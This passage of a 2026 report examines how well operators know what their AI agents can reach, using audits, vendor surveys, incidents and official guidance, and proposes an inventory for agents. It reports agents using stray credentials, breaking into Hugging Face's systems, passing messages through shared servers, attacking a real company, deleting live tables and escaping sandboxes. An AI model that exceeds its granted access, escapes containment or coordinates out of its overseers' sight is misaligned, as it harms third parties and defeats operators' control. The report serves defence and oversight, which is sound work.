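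The same selection makes operators look quicker to notice problems than they are. PocketOS noticed within ten minutes because its product stopped working. If the agent had only used the token to read something, Crane might never have found out, and nobody could have published a detection delay. Anthropic's own systems kept working during its security tests, and it took months to notice some of the break-ins.

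Even a careful operator can report only what it has observed. On 20 July, OpenAI wrote that it had observed no serious circumvention of safeguards since restoring access to its long-running model several weeks earlier. That may well be true of the monitored internal use it was describing, but other OpenAI agents had spent part of the previous two weeks inside Hugging Face's systems. Those agents were part of research runs that OpenAI was monitoring less closely, and it connected this activity to them only on the day it published the post.

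## How well operators know what their agents can reach

Government audits provide some of the best evidence on operators' inventories, because auditors examine the records instead of asking staff about their confidence. USDA OIG's *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence Technology at USDA* (2026) reports that the US Department of Agriculture's 2024 inventory listed 82 AI uses in operation. The inspectors couldn't verify that the list was complete, because the department relied entirely on project owners to report their AI uses once a year.

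Seventy-three of the 82 had started operating without the required security authorisation and didn't appear in the department's system for tracking security reviews. Someone who checked only that system would have found at most nine.

Other US agencies had similar gaps. GAO (2026), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, found that the tax agency's inventory was incomplete. The missing entries included several tools that officials said the agency had contracted to help build criminal cases. The Small Business Administration published no inventory from 2021 to 2024, although federal rules required one every year, according to MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns*.

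These audits cover AI systems in general, many of which are probably not agents. But an agency that has trouble listing its AI systems is unlikely to have listed the accounts and data each one can reach.

Australia's financial regulator, APRA, examined a selection of large banks, insurers and pension funds in late 2025 and found that they had not yet adapted their identity and access management systems for AI agents (APRA, 2026). The firms also relied on samples and one-off checks, which can miss later changes. APRA gives no percentages, but it had no product to sell and could question the firms because it supervises them.

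### What security teams report

Surveys cover agents more often than audits do, but companies that sell tools for finding agents or controlling their access paid for most of these surveys. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, ran two of them. *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* (2026) reports a January 2026 survey of 418 IT and security professionals. Token Security paid for that survey and helped write the questions. Another vendor, Strata, commissioned the survey behind *The Visibility Gap in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026).

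Vendors also publish their own surveys, including Delinea's *Identity Security Report 2026* (2026) and Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026), which covers more than 300 security executives. Çıtak (2026) reports on a survey by Saviynt and Cybersecurity Insiders of 235 security leaders at large companies. Biometric Update's *Lack of visibility into AI agents and identities brings threats to orgs* covers a survey by Permiso. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports on a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers.

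Several of these surveys ask about "non-human identities", meaning accounts and credentials that belong to software instead of people. Agents' accounts are one kind.

| What organisations reported | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| They can track non-human identities | 95% | Biometric Update |
| They have visibility into how AI accesses data and systems | 84% | Zorz |
| They are very confident they can discover non-human identities with access to production systems | 82% | Delinea |
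| They have high confidence in their visibility into agents | 68% | Cloud Security Alliance, with Token Security |
| They can see and audit every action an agent takes | 49% | Zorz |
| They can confidently say where their agents are, what the agents can access or what they may do | Under 50% | Okta |
| They check in real time how non-human identities and agents are used | Under 33% | Delinea |
| They can reliably trace agents' actions to a person or system in all environments | 28% | Cloud Security Alliance, with Strata |
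| They keep a real-time registry of agents | 21% | Cloud Security Alliance, with Strata |
| They have full visibility into their AI identities | 8% at most | Çıtak |

Differences in wording explain much of the range from 95% to 8%. An organisation with some records can say it tracks software accounts, but few security chiefs would claim full visibility into anything. The question about registries is more useful because a registry either exists or doesn't. Besides the 21% of organisations with a real-time registry, 32% keep records that aren't updated in real time, so about half have some list of their agents.

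Token Security's headline figure is misleading. According to the press release, 82% of enterprises have unknown agents, but respondents reported discovering a previously unknown agent in the past year, which means they now knew about it. A company that searches often will also find more agents than one that never looks, so a "yes" could be a good sign.

Still, 68% were highly confident and 82% had made such a discovery, so at least half of the respondents must have reported both. Their confidence evidently didn't depend on having a complete list.

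Vendors have a commercial reason to show that customers are confident but unprepared, and asking a broad question followed by a strict one tends to produce that result. The answers are also self-reports that nobody checked against the organisations' systems. The overall pattern is probably right, since the auditors also found incomplete lists, but the exact percentages deserve little weight.

Earlier figures are hard to compare with these. Okta's *AI Agents at Work 2026* (2026) reports that in the previous year's survey, 91% of organisations used agents and 10% had a well-developed strategy for managing non-human identities (software accounts). About half now have a strategy for managing AI. This may be real progress, but having a strategy for AI is also a looser requirement than having a well-developed one for non-human identities.

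Surveys of credentials have similar problems. SANS Institute's *2026 SANS State of Identity Threats & Defenses Survey Insights Event* (2026) reports that 92% of organisations fail to replace most of their non-human credentials every 90 days. But according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Governance Gaps Emerge as AI Agents Drive 76% Increase in NHIs*, 59% replace fewer than half of them every 90 days and another 15% don't know their rate, so the share that fails to replace most of them is between 59% and 74%. The 92% seems to include everyone except the 8% who replace more than three quarters of their credentials in that time.

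SANS surveyed over 500 people, 85% of them in the United States. Even by the corrected figure, most of their organisations leave many credentials in place for more than three months.

In another survey, about four in ten companies hadn't yet worked out how their agents log in to the services they use (Pogorelec, 2026, *AI agent API security hasn't caught up with agents already running*). An operator who doesn't know which credential an agent uses can't list what that credential permits.

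### Why inventories fall behind

Every entry in an inventory can be correct and the inventory can still understate what an agent can do. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (Salomon, Shaked and Noga, 2026) describes three developers who had turned off their coding agents' requests for approval and whose working environments contained credentials for production databases. Two of the agents deleted tables from live systems while debugging.

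No harm followed because the tables were temporary and the developers had intended to rebuild them, but nothing in the set-up would have stopped an agent from deleting an important table. Checking only the approval setting or only the credentials would not have revealed this risk, because it came from the combination. This is one anonymised case from a security vendor, so it shows how such a gap can arise but not how common it is.

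Agents often use permissions granted to someone else. In the survey behind Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?*, most respondents said that agents at least sometimes inherit access meant for a person or another system. If a developer gains access to a new database, an agent running under the developer's account gains it too. The agent's own settings haven't changed, so reviewing them wouldn't reveal the new access.

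The broad permissions that operators grant at the outset also tend to stay in place. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes approvals that cover a broad tool or account before work begins. Raghu Nandakumara of the security company Illumio told Zorz that organisations plan to narrow access once they understand the agent better, "but that day rarely comes". Only a quarter of respondents in that survey named an explicit definition of what an agent may do as one of their two main controls.

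Old access then accumulates. Pogorelec (2026), in *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data*, reports on data that Arrakis Security collected from thousands of its customers' agents over 12 weeks. About 76% of the agents that were switched on hadn't run in 60 days but kept their credentials and connections. Some of these may run quarterly. A quarterly schedule can't explain the 44% that hadn't run in 180 days, although a few of those might run yearly.

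Arrakis also found that 19% of agents used non-expiring keys or tokens written directly into their settings. These findings are better evidence than the surveys because they are measurements rather than opinions. But the customers of a company that secures agents may not be typical. They may be more careful than average, or they may have bought the product because they had a problem.

Only 21% of respondents in Token Security's survey had a formal process for removing agents they no longer used, and APRA also observed weak controls over agent removal.

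Employees also add tools to agents, often through MCP servers, small programs that connect an agent to a service or to files through a common standard. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) cites figures from the security vendor Snyk, which examined nearly 10,000 developer environments and found at least one MCP server in about half. Some of these servers were missing from the company's central inventory. A local MCP server runs with the permissions of the person who installed it, so a developer can extend an agent's access in a few minutes without asking anyone.

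In the Arrakis data, some agents could hand a task to a second agent with its own credentials and receive the result. The first agent could therefore get information it had no permission to read directly. Some agents also had connections to services outside their listed integrations.

Finally, a correct record can become wrong because of someone else's software update. Canale and Soulis built a program that detects agents on Windows computers, partly by looking for the folders that known products create. It reported a GitHub command-line agent that wasn't installed, because another GitHub tool had begun using the same folder. An update that gave an existing tool a new ability could also leave the record missing an entry.

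### No direct test of an inventory

The best evidence on M(t) would come from taking an operator's inventory, trying to reach as much as possible from the agent's starting point, and counting the things reached that the inventory doesn't list. Nobody seems to have published such a study.

The Arrakis data come close to measuring how well operators know what their agents can reach, since they compare agents' listed integrations with their actual connections, but the published account doesn't give the share of agents with unlisted connections. Canale and Soulis tested whether their program could find agents, but not whether it could find what those agents could reach. AISI's search of its own cloud platform found a flaw its staff hadn't known about, but AISI didn't compare the results with a complete list made beforehand.

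A proper test wouldn't be very hard to run. A company could hide a known number of unused credentials and open connections in a copy of its network, then give its staff and an agent the same amount of time to find them. This would measure how quickly each finds them in the same environment, which none of the incidents or surveys does.

### Time and cost

*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis et al., 2026) reports one of the few figures for the time and money needed to prepare an agent's environment. In its experiment, OpenClaw, running on Claude Opus 4.6, had to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. Setting up the virtual machine, the logging and the agent's email, GitHub and Apple accounts took about eight person-hours and $50 in model fees. The agent then built and submitted the app in about 45 minutes.

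The agent did a different job from the people, so this doesn't mean it was ten times as fast. Most of the eight hours went to building the environment rather than listing its contents. Kapoor and colleagues started with a new machine and new accounts, so they knew what they had put there. An operator who puts an agent into a ten-year-old company network also has to find what everyone else left behind, which could take far longer.

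If each agent took eight hours to prepare, one person would need 20 working weeks to prepare 100 agents. Much of the work would carry over, but only between agents that use the same environment.

The records an operator needs are usually in several places. Permiso's *2026 State of Identity Security Report* found that 71% of organisations use between three and ten separate tools to see which identities they have. In Strata's survey, 60% of agent registries were in a custom database and 42% in the system that manages logins, so some organisations must keep more than one registry. Most organisations still manage AI identities with older tools and manual processes, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *The State of Non-Human Identity and AI Security* (2026).

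The published evidence doesn't seem to include measurements of how long it takes to complete an access review or find a leaked credential, but companies do report how often they check. Sophos' *The State of Identity Security 2026* (2026) covers 5,000 IT and security leaders in 17 countries. Sophos sells security services and commissioned the survey, but the sample is large.

| Activity | Continually | Weekly | Quarterly | Every six months | Yearly or less often |
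|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing or auditing service accounts and other non-human identities | 11.1% | 23.1% | 37.7% | 19.7% | 7.5% |
| Monitoring for leaked credentials | 17.9% | 26.6% | 31.4% | 16.6% | 6.6% |

If someone leaves a credential in a file on a random day, the next check is about 45 days away on average for a company that checks every quarter, and about three months away for one that checks every six months. Even then, the check may not cover that file. OpenAI's long-running model took an hour to find a weakness in its sandbox, so at these intervals an agent that comes across the credential will usually find it before the company does.

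In Sophos's survey, 72% of organisations said they replace or audit their non-human identities at least quarterly. That looks better than SANS's figures, but an audit alone was enough to count, and Sophos didn't ask how many accounts it covered. A company that audits a tenth of its accounts every quarter could truthfully give that answer.

### Advantages operators have over agents

The surveys mostly show that operators check too rarely, not that they couldn't keep up if they tried. Software can do much of the checking. Canale and Soulis's program runs every hour, and each scan takes about 154 milliseconds. In their test with 12 artificial agents, it found ten in all five runs and the other two in three. It raised no false alarms on nine harmless programs, three of which behaved exactly like agents but contacted ordinary services.

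The conditions were favourable because the scans ran seconds after the agents started. In a separate experiment, the program scanned at 40 random moments for an agent that connected to its model only intermittently, and found it 15 times. If each scan independently had the same chance of success, hourly scans would have about a 90% chance of finding the agent within five hours, provided it kept running. The program missed an agent that ran for only five seconds, and another inside a Linux system running within Windows.

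After finding an agent, an operator still has to work out what it can reach. Automated security testing can help. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) cites a healthcare organisation that ran nine agents for 90 days under strict controls, where such testing found four serious problems.

According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, the large cloud providers let operators set permissions for each agent or for groups of its tools. An administrator can read those permissions directly, while an agent without administrative rights may have to discover them by making requests and seeing which ones succeed. But the cloud settings show only which services an agent may call, not whether a particular call makes sense for its task. They also don't cover a token that someone has pasted into a file, or a credential that a stranger has leaked online.

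Operators' greatest advantage is probably that they can start first. Kapoor and colleagues did two dry runs before the real one and fixed several problems they found. An operator who spends a day examining an environment beforehand may finish before the agent starts, even if the agent would have been much faster. The advantage lasts until the environment changes, so a one-off review is less useful where staff add tools every week.

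Agents can also lose track of what they have found. During the ten days that Apple took to review the app, Kapoor and colleagues' agent forgot where its Apple credentials were and had to ask for help. D(t) can therefore shrink, at least for one agent on a long task, while an operator's written record remains available.

A faster inventory helps only if the operator acts on it. APRA found that firms were using AI to identify weaknesses but struggled to fix them as quickly. When weaknesses are identified but not fixed, M(t) grows while R stays the same size, and an agent can still use a path that has been on the operator's list for months.

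## What to list before giving an agent broad access

In the 2026 incidents, agents used shared servers, each other's notes and strangers' websites as well as their own accounts. An inventory for an agent therefore has to cover more than an ordinary access review does.

### Eight things to list

| What to list | What to record | A case where this went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Identities and credentials | Every account and key the agent can use or read, including those in files and settings, with owner and expiry date | PocketOS's agent found a powerful token in an unrelated file |
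| Permissions | What each credential actually allows | A setup mistake gave a shared Hugging Face account full administrator rights |
| Network paths out | Direct connections, and services that can pass on a request | OpenAI's agents got online through a package server |
| Other agents and shared storage | Every place where one agent can leave something that another can read | The same server became a message board |
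| Outside parties | People and organisations the agent could affect, and real names that resemble test targets | Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company with nearly the same name as its fictional target |
| Traces of the operator | Names of staff, projects and the organisation in files and settings | OpenClaw worked out that AISI was running it |
| Scope | Permitted and forbidden actions, and the purpose of each connection | AISI's agents used approved internet access against real people |
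| Who can stop the agent | Names, cover for nights and weekends, and what else has to be shut off | OpenAI's staff traced an alert to a test in June and let it continue |

The list needs separate columns for what the operator meant to grant and what a test showed the agent could do. Where the columns differ, as they would have for PocketOS's token, the operator has to remove the extra access or decide the agent should have it.

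Credentials take the most searching to find. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post, warns that people often leave keys and tokens unprotected in configuration files, text notes and logs. Recording a key's owner therefore doesn't show who else can use it. The post also discourages running an agent under an employee's account, partly because the agent can then impersonate the employee. An agent with its own identity is easier to list, and its actions are easier to distinguish from a person's in the logs.

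Shared storage includes anything an agent can write to, even if nobody thinks of it as storage. OpenAI's agents, for example, used folder names for messages. According to OpenAI's timeline, agents also coordinated on a second package server in June. An operator with a single entry for "the package server" could have checked the wrong one.

Outside parties are easy to forget because they don't appear in the operator's systems. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described an AI assistant that changed a gym's booking system to reserve classes beyond the permitted period. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't undo this. Its user had asked for a booking but hadn't approved either step. A list of the user's accounts would have included the gym but not the other customer.

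The operator should keep the finished inventory where the agent can't read it and use it as a hint.

### What official guidance asks for

The closest thing to an official inventory is in the May 2026 guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five other cyber agencies. The agencies recommend a registry in which every agent has its own keys and approved roles. The operator should regularly compare the registry with the agents actually running, and refuse access to any agent or key that isn't on it. They also recommend a registry of third-party components, a list of approved tools and their versions, and a record of every permission that one agent passes to another, with an expiry date.

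The registry is much more useful than a description if agents are refused access to anything unlisted, because an omission then blocks an agent instead of leaving a hidden path open. But this works only at services that check the registry. PocketOS's token worked at Railway, an outside company that would have had no reason to check PocketOS's registry.

The agencies also advise operators never to give agents broad or unrestricted access, and to use them only for low-risk tasks that involve nothing sensitive. An operator who follows this strictly wouldn't give a coding agent broad access, but many companies already do, and the rest of the guidance is still useful to them.

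NIST's work on agents is at an earlier stage. In January 2026 it published a *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*. In the February paper, Booth and colleagues asked which details an agent's identity must include, whether those details should last only as long as a task, and how to judge the sensitivity of data that an agent combines from several sources. An inventory that lists each source separately would not show how sensitive the combined data is.

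*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the paper drew over 600 formal responses. NIST's cybersecurity centre has since published a summary of them and is collecting further comments as it releases material (NCCoE, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*). The centre followed the August post with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), but has not yet published its planned practical guide.

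A separate NIST project, under way since 2025, is adapting the agency's general catalogue of security controls to AI. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists planned versions for single agents and for groups of agents. The draft outline it offers so far is for predictive AI. ("Super intelligence" is the term that a September 2026 executive order requires US agencies to use in place of "artificial intelligence".)

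NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) focuses more on incidents than on lists. Its ten voluntary practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, but may also apply to companies that deploy them. They include testing the monitors themselves, shutting down unwanted activity, and verifying containment before restarting. OpenAI's July restart is a good example of why containment should be verified first, since its agents were back online within two days of the rebuild.

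The three agencies count an event as a control incident if an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's policies or controls. The policies can be explicit or implicit, so an action can count even if the operator never wrote down the rule it broke. But staff who have to decide at night whether to stop an agent will find a written rule much easier to apply.

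The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) recommends treating every agent as a privileged insider with limits on its access. This is a helpful starting point because companies already have procedures for listing what an administrator can do. The comparison to an insider fits less well when an operator runs a thousand copies of the same agent and the copies can share what they find.

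The table compares the guidance with Anthropic's August 2026 practices for partners that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards.

| Item | Australian Signals Directorate | NIST's August post | Anthropic's testing practices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identities and credentials | Registry of agents, each with its own keys | Separate identity for each agent, tied to the person or system operating it | Keys for the model stay outside the sandbox |
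| Permissions | The minimum for each task, with changes logged | Narrow and short-lived | Permitted actions stated in the prompt |
| Network paths out | Human approval for outgoing connections | Sandboxes for agents on employees' computers | No internet by default, checked before every evaluation |
| Other agents | Logged exchanges and expiring delegations | Permissions that narrow as agents delegate | Not covered |
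| Outside parties | Registry of third-party components | Not covered | Targets stated in the prompt |
| Traces of the operator | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Scope | Explicit rules on what not to do | Plans that a person approves in advance | Stated in every prompt |
| Who can stop the agent | People able to interrupt a task, with clear responsibility | Human approval, used sparingly | A monitor that alerts a person and ends the run |

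Some gaps reflect each document's purpose. NIST's post is about identity, and Anthropic's practices are for hacking tests. Most companies also have little reason to hide who they are from their own agents. The documents cover outside parties only briefly, which is harder to defend because those parties bore much of the harm in the 2026 incidents.

The clearest difference is over human approval. The Australian Signals Directorate wants a person to approve actions where mistakes would have serious consequences, such as deleting critical records. NIST warns that people who receive too many requests start clicking "allow" without reading them. If an agent makes 200 requests a day and a person spends ten seconds on each, the reviews take more than half an hour a day and none of them is careful. An operator can follow both pieces of advice by first narrowing the agent's permissions so that only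 a few important requests reach a person.

### A small firm's coding agent

Suppose a twelve-person company makes stock-control software for garden centres. It wants a coding agent to fix bugs and test the fixes, so it gives the agent access to its code repository and cloud account. A developer writes a short list of what the agent can use.

A colleague who didn't write the list then checks it by testing what the agent's credentials give access to and searching the files the agent can read.

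| Item | List as first written | What the check adds | Change before launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code repository | Read and change the stock-control code | The login opens all nine of the company's repositories and can release software to customers | Limit the login to one repository and have a person make each release |
| Cloud account | Run the test server and test database | The key also controls the live customer database and its backups | Move the test systems to a separate account with a new key |
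| Package server | Download software packages | The server can fetch files from any website and accepts uploads | Allow only approved packages and turn off uploads |
| Credentials | One login and one cloud key | An old settings file contains a former contractor's key, which still works | Cancel the key and delete the file |
| Other agents | Nothing | The support team's agent uses the same shared folder | Give each agent its own folder |
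| Outside parties | Nothing | The test data includes real customers' email addresses, and an invented customer has the same name as a real garden centre | Replace the addresses and the name |
| Traces of the operator | Nothing | Employees' names appear throughout the code's history | None |
| Scope | "Fix bugs" | The instructions don't cover what to do when the agent lacks access | Add forbidden actions, and tell the agent to stop and ask |
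| Who can stop the agent | Head of development | Nobody covers nights, and closing the agent's program leaves its keys working | Name a second person and practise cancelling the keys |

Everything on the developer's list was true, but the list was incomplete. It said the agent could run the test database, and the same key could also delete the live one. The developer had listed only what the company wanted the agent to do, so the ability to delete the live database appeared only in the check.

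The contractor's key is probably the most urgent item. Cancelling the key makes every copy useless. Deleting the settings file wouldn't be enough, because repositories keep old versions of files and somebody may have copied the key elsewhere.

The company should also cancel that key before it narrows the agent's other permissions. Some bugs may appear only with live data, so an agent limited to the test account will sometimes get stuck. Agents in the training logs often searched for other access when they got stuck. If the old key still works, removing the agent's legitimate access to live data could make it more likely to find and use that key. An instruction to stop and ask gives the agent another option, though the earlier incidents suggest that an instruction alone isn't reliable.

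The drawbacks of these changes are that the agent can no longer release an urgent fix at three in the morning and somebody has to answer its questions. The company may decide later that the agent can be trusted with more access. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends expanding access in stages, and the company could repeat the check at each stage.

The company can leave the employees' names in, since it isn't trying to disguise a test and removing them from years of history would be a lot of work for little benefit. An evaluator might reasonably decide otherwise.

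After the changes, the agent can reach one repository, one test account and a set of approved packages. Operators can much more realistically make a complete list of these than of nine repositories, a live business and the open internet.

### Testing and renewing the list

The colleague's check could still miss things, such as an unknown flaw in the package server. It also describes the company only as it was on the day of the check.

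Anthropic asks its testing partners to look for weaknesses by having the model first analyse the sandbox's configuration and then try to escape. The escape attempt can catch mistakes like the misconfigured router in AISI's Zero Energy test.

Telling a model to escape is risky in itself, so Anthropic wants close human supervision, no internet access and ideally a second sandbox around the first. The model should stop and report if it gets out. After Mythos Preview escaped as instructed, it also made public posts that nobody had asked for, which is a good reason for these precautions.

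Anthropic also recommends testing at length if the real evaluation will involve hundreds or thousands of runs. If one run in 1,000 would find a particular way out, an operator would need about 3,000 independent test runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A company of twelve people is unlikely to run that many, so it has more to gain from removing connections than from trying to prove them safe.

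Even a well-tested list goes out of date. If there is a 5% chance each week that somebody opens a new path by adding a tool, changing a role or leaving a key in a file, the chance of at least one new path is about 49% after 13 weeks and 74% after 26. A quarterly review would therefore often start with an outdated inventory. Operators would do better to repeat the check after each change and use the quarterly review to catch changes nobody noticed.

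The operator should count a new model as a change, even if the permissions stay the same. A stronger agent may find a path that an older one missed, as happened when Anthropic rechecked its training environments.

Software can also act on outdated permissions. In one of the Australian Signals Directorate's scenarios, a customer-support agent checks its permissions when it starts and then reuses the saved result. An intruder who takes over one of its components can use functions that should have required a new check. The agencies recommend checking permissions at every request, so that a correction to the list takes effect immediately.

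Narrow, short-lived credentials limit the damage from whatever the list misses. The agencies want credentials to expire when the job is done, so that a key forgotten in a log is useless by the time another agent reads it. But at OpenAI on 9 July, agents obtained year-long access tokens from the rebuilt package server. Short expiry helps less when an agent can keep requesting new credentials, so the operator also has to limit what each credential can do.

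### Changes at OpenAI and Anthropic

Both companies have moved towards blocking connections by default instead of trying to anticipate every misuse. OpenAI is removing outbound network access across its research clusters, except to a small set of approved destinations. It now requires high-risk code to run inside virtual machines, and is isolating, restricting or replacing the supporting services that remain reachable. Other controls are meant to stop a compromised service from creating new network paths.

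Anthropic also set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. Its security drive began in April, before the break-ins came to light, and at one point occupied about 150 product engineers. The company reduced the number of accounts with permanent access to sensitive systems, retired some shared internal services and made the remaining ones verify each other's identity.

Anthropic concedes that this work missed evaluations, especially those run by other companies. It had relied largely on a single layer of defence for these, the configuration of the test environment. It paused external cyber tests of unreleased models and has since resumed them under the new practices. Partners must now also confirm that each challenge has a solution, which should reduce the number of agents that get stuck and look elsewhere.

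The companies are also testing their own containment more often. OpenAI is building tools that use its models to look for weaknesses, along with decoys that raise an alarm when an agent touches them. Anthropic has its unreleased models try to break out of its sandboxes. When it reviewed recent internal evaluations, it found several misconfigurations that models had used. None led to a compromise of systems outside the sandbox, but the staff who set up those evaluations evidently did not fully understand how they were configured.

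Both companies are making it easier to stop an agent. Anthropic's new monitor blocks an attempted escape before the action runs, ends the task and alerts a person. OpenAI is developing ways to halt evaluations for a particular type of agent or task, and to end them automatically if nobody answers an alert. It is also deciding in advance who may pause an activity, isolate a system or approve a restart.

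These are the companies' own descriptions, and some of the work was unfinished when they published them. OpenAI says it is "developing" several of the tools, and some of Anthropic's high-risk training environments were still paused at the end of August. The measures address the known failures well, but it is too early to tell how well they will work against new ones.

They also do little for the garden-centre company. Anthropic's testing practices don't apply to customers who use its models with the normal safeguards. Those safeguards may stop an agent from attacking a stranger, but the company won't learn from them that an old contractor's key still works.

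### The European Commission's questions

So far, most of this guidance is voluntary. However, the European Union's AI Act requires the developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce the risks their models pose. The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce those rules since 2 August 2026.

OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the AI Office documents about the incidents, but the office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), as summarised in Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said in October that the office's requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how models are used, but she didn't name the companies. The security questions include whether models run in environments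 they can't break out of.

Formal investigations could open in December 2026 or January 2027, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The European Commission wanted to know whether the breaches had affected any organisations based in the EU. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic. If it finds a violation, it can fine a company up to 3% of yearly sales.

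It is unclear whether the Act covers these incidents. It exempts research activities, and legal experts have questioned whether the Commission can act on something that happened during testing. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

The exemption makes sense for an experiment that stays inside a laboratory but is harder to apply to one in which agents break into another company's live systems. If the Commission's view prevails, a developer may have to show that, before a test began, it had properly assessed what its agents could reach. An inventory with dated test results would be much stronger evidence of that than a statement that the sandbox had no internet access.
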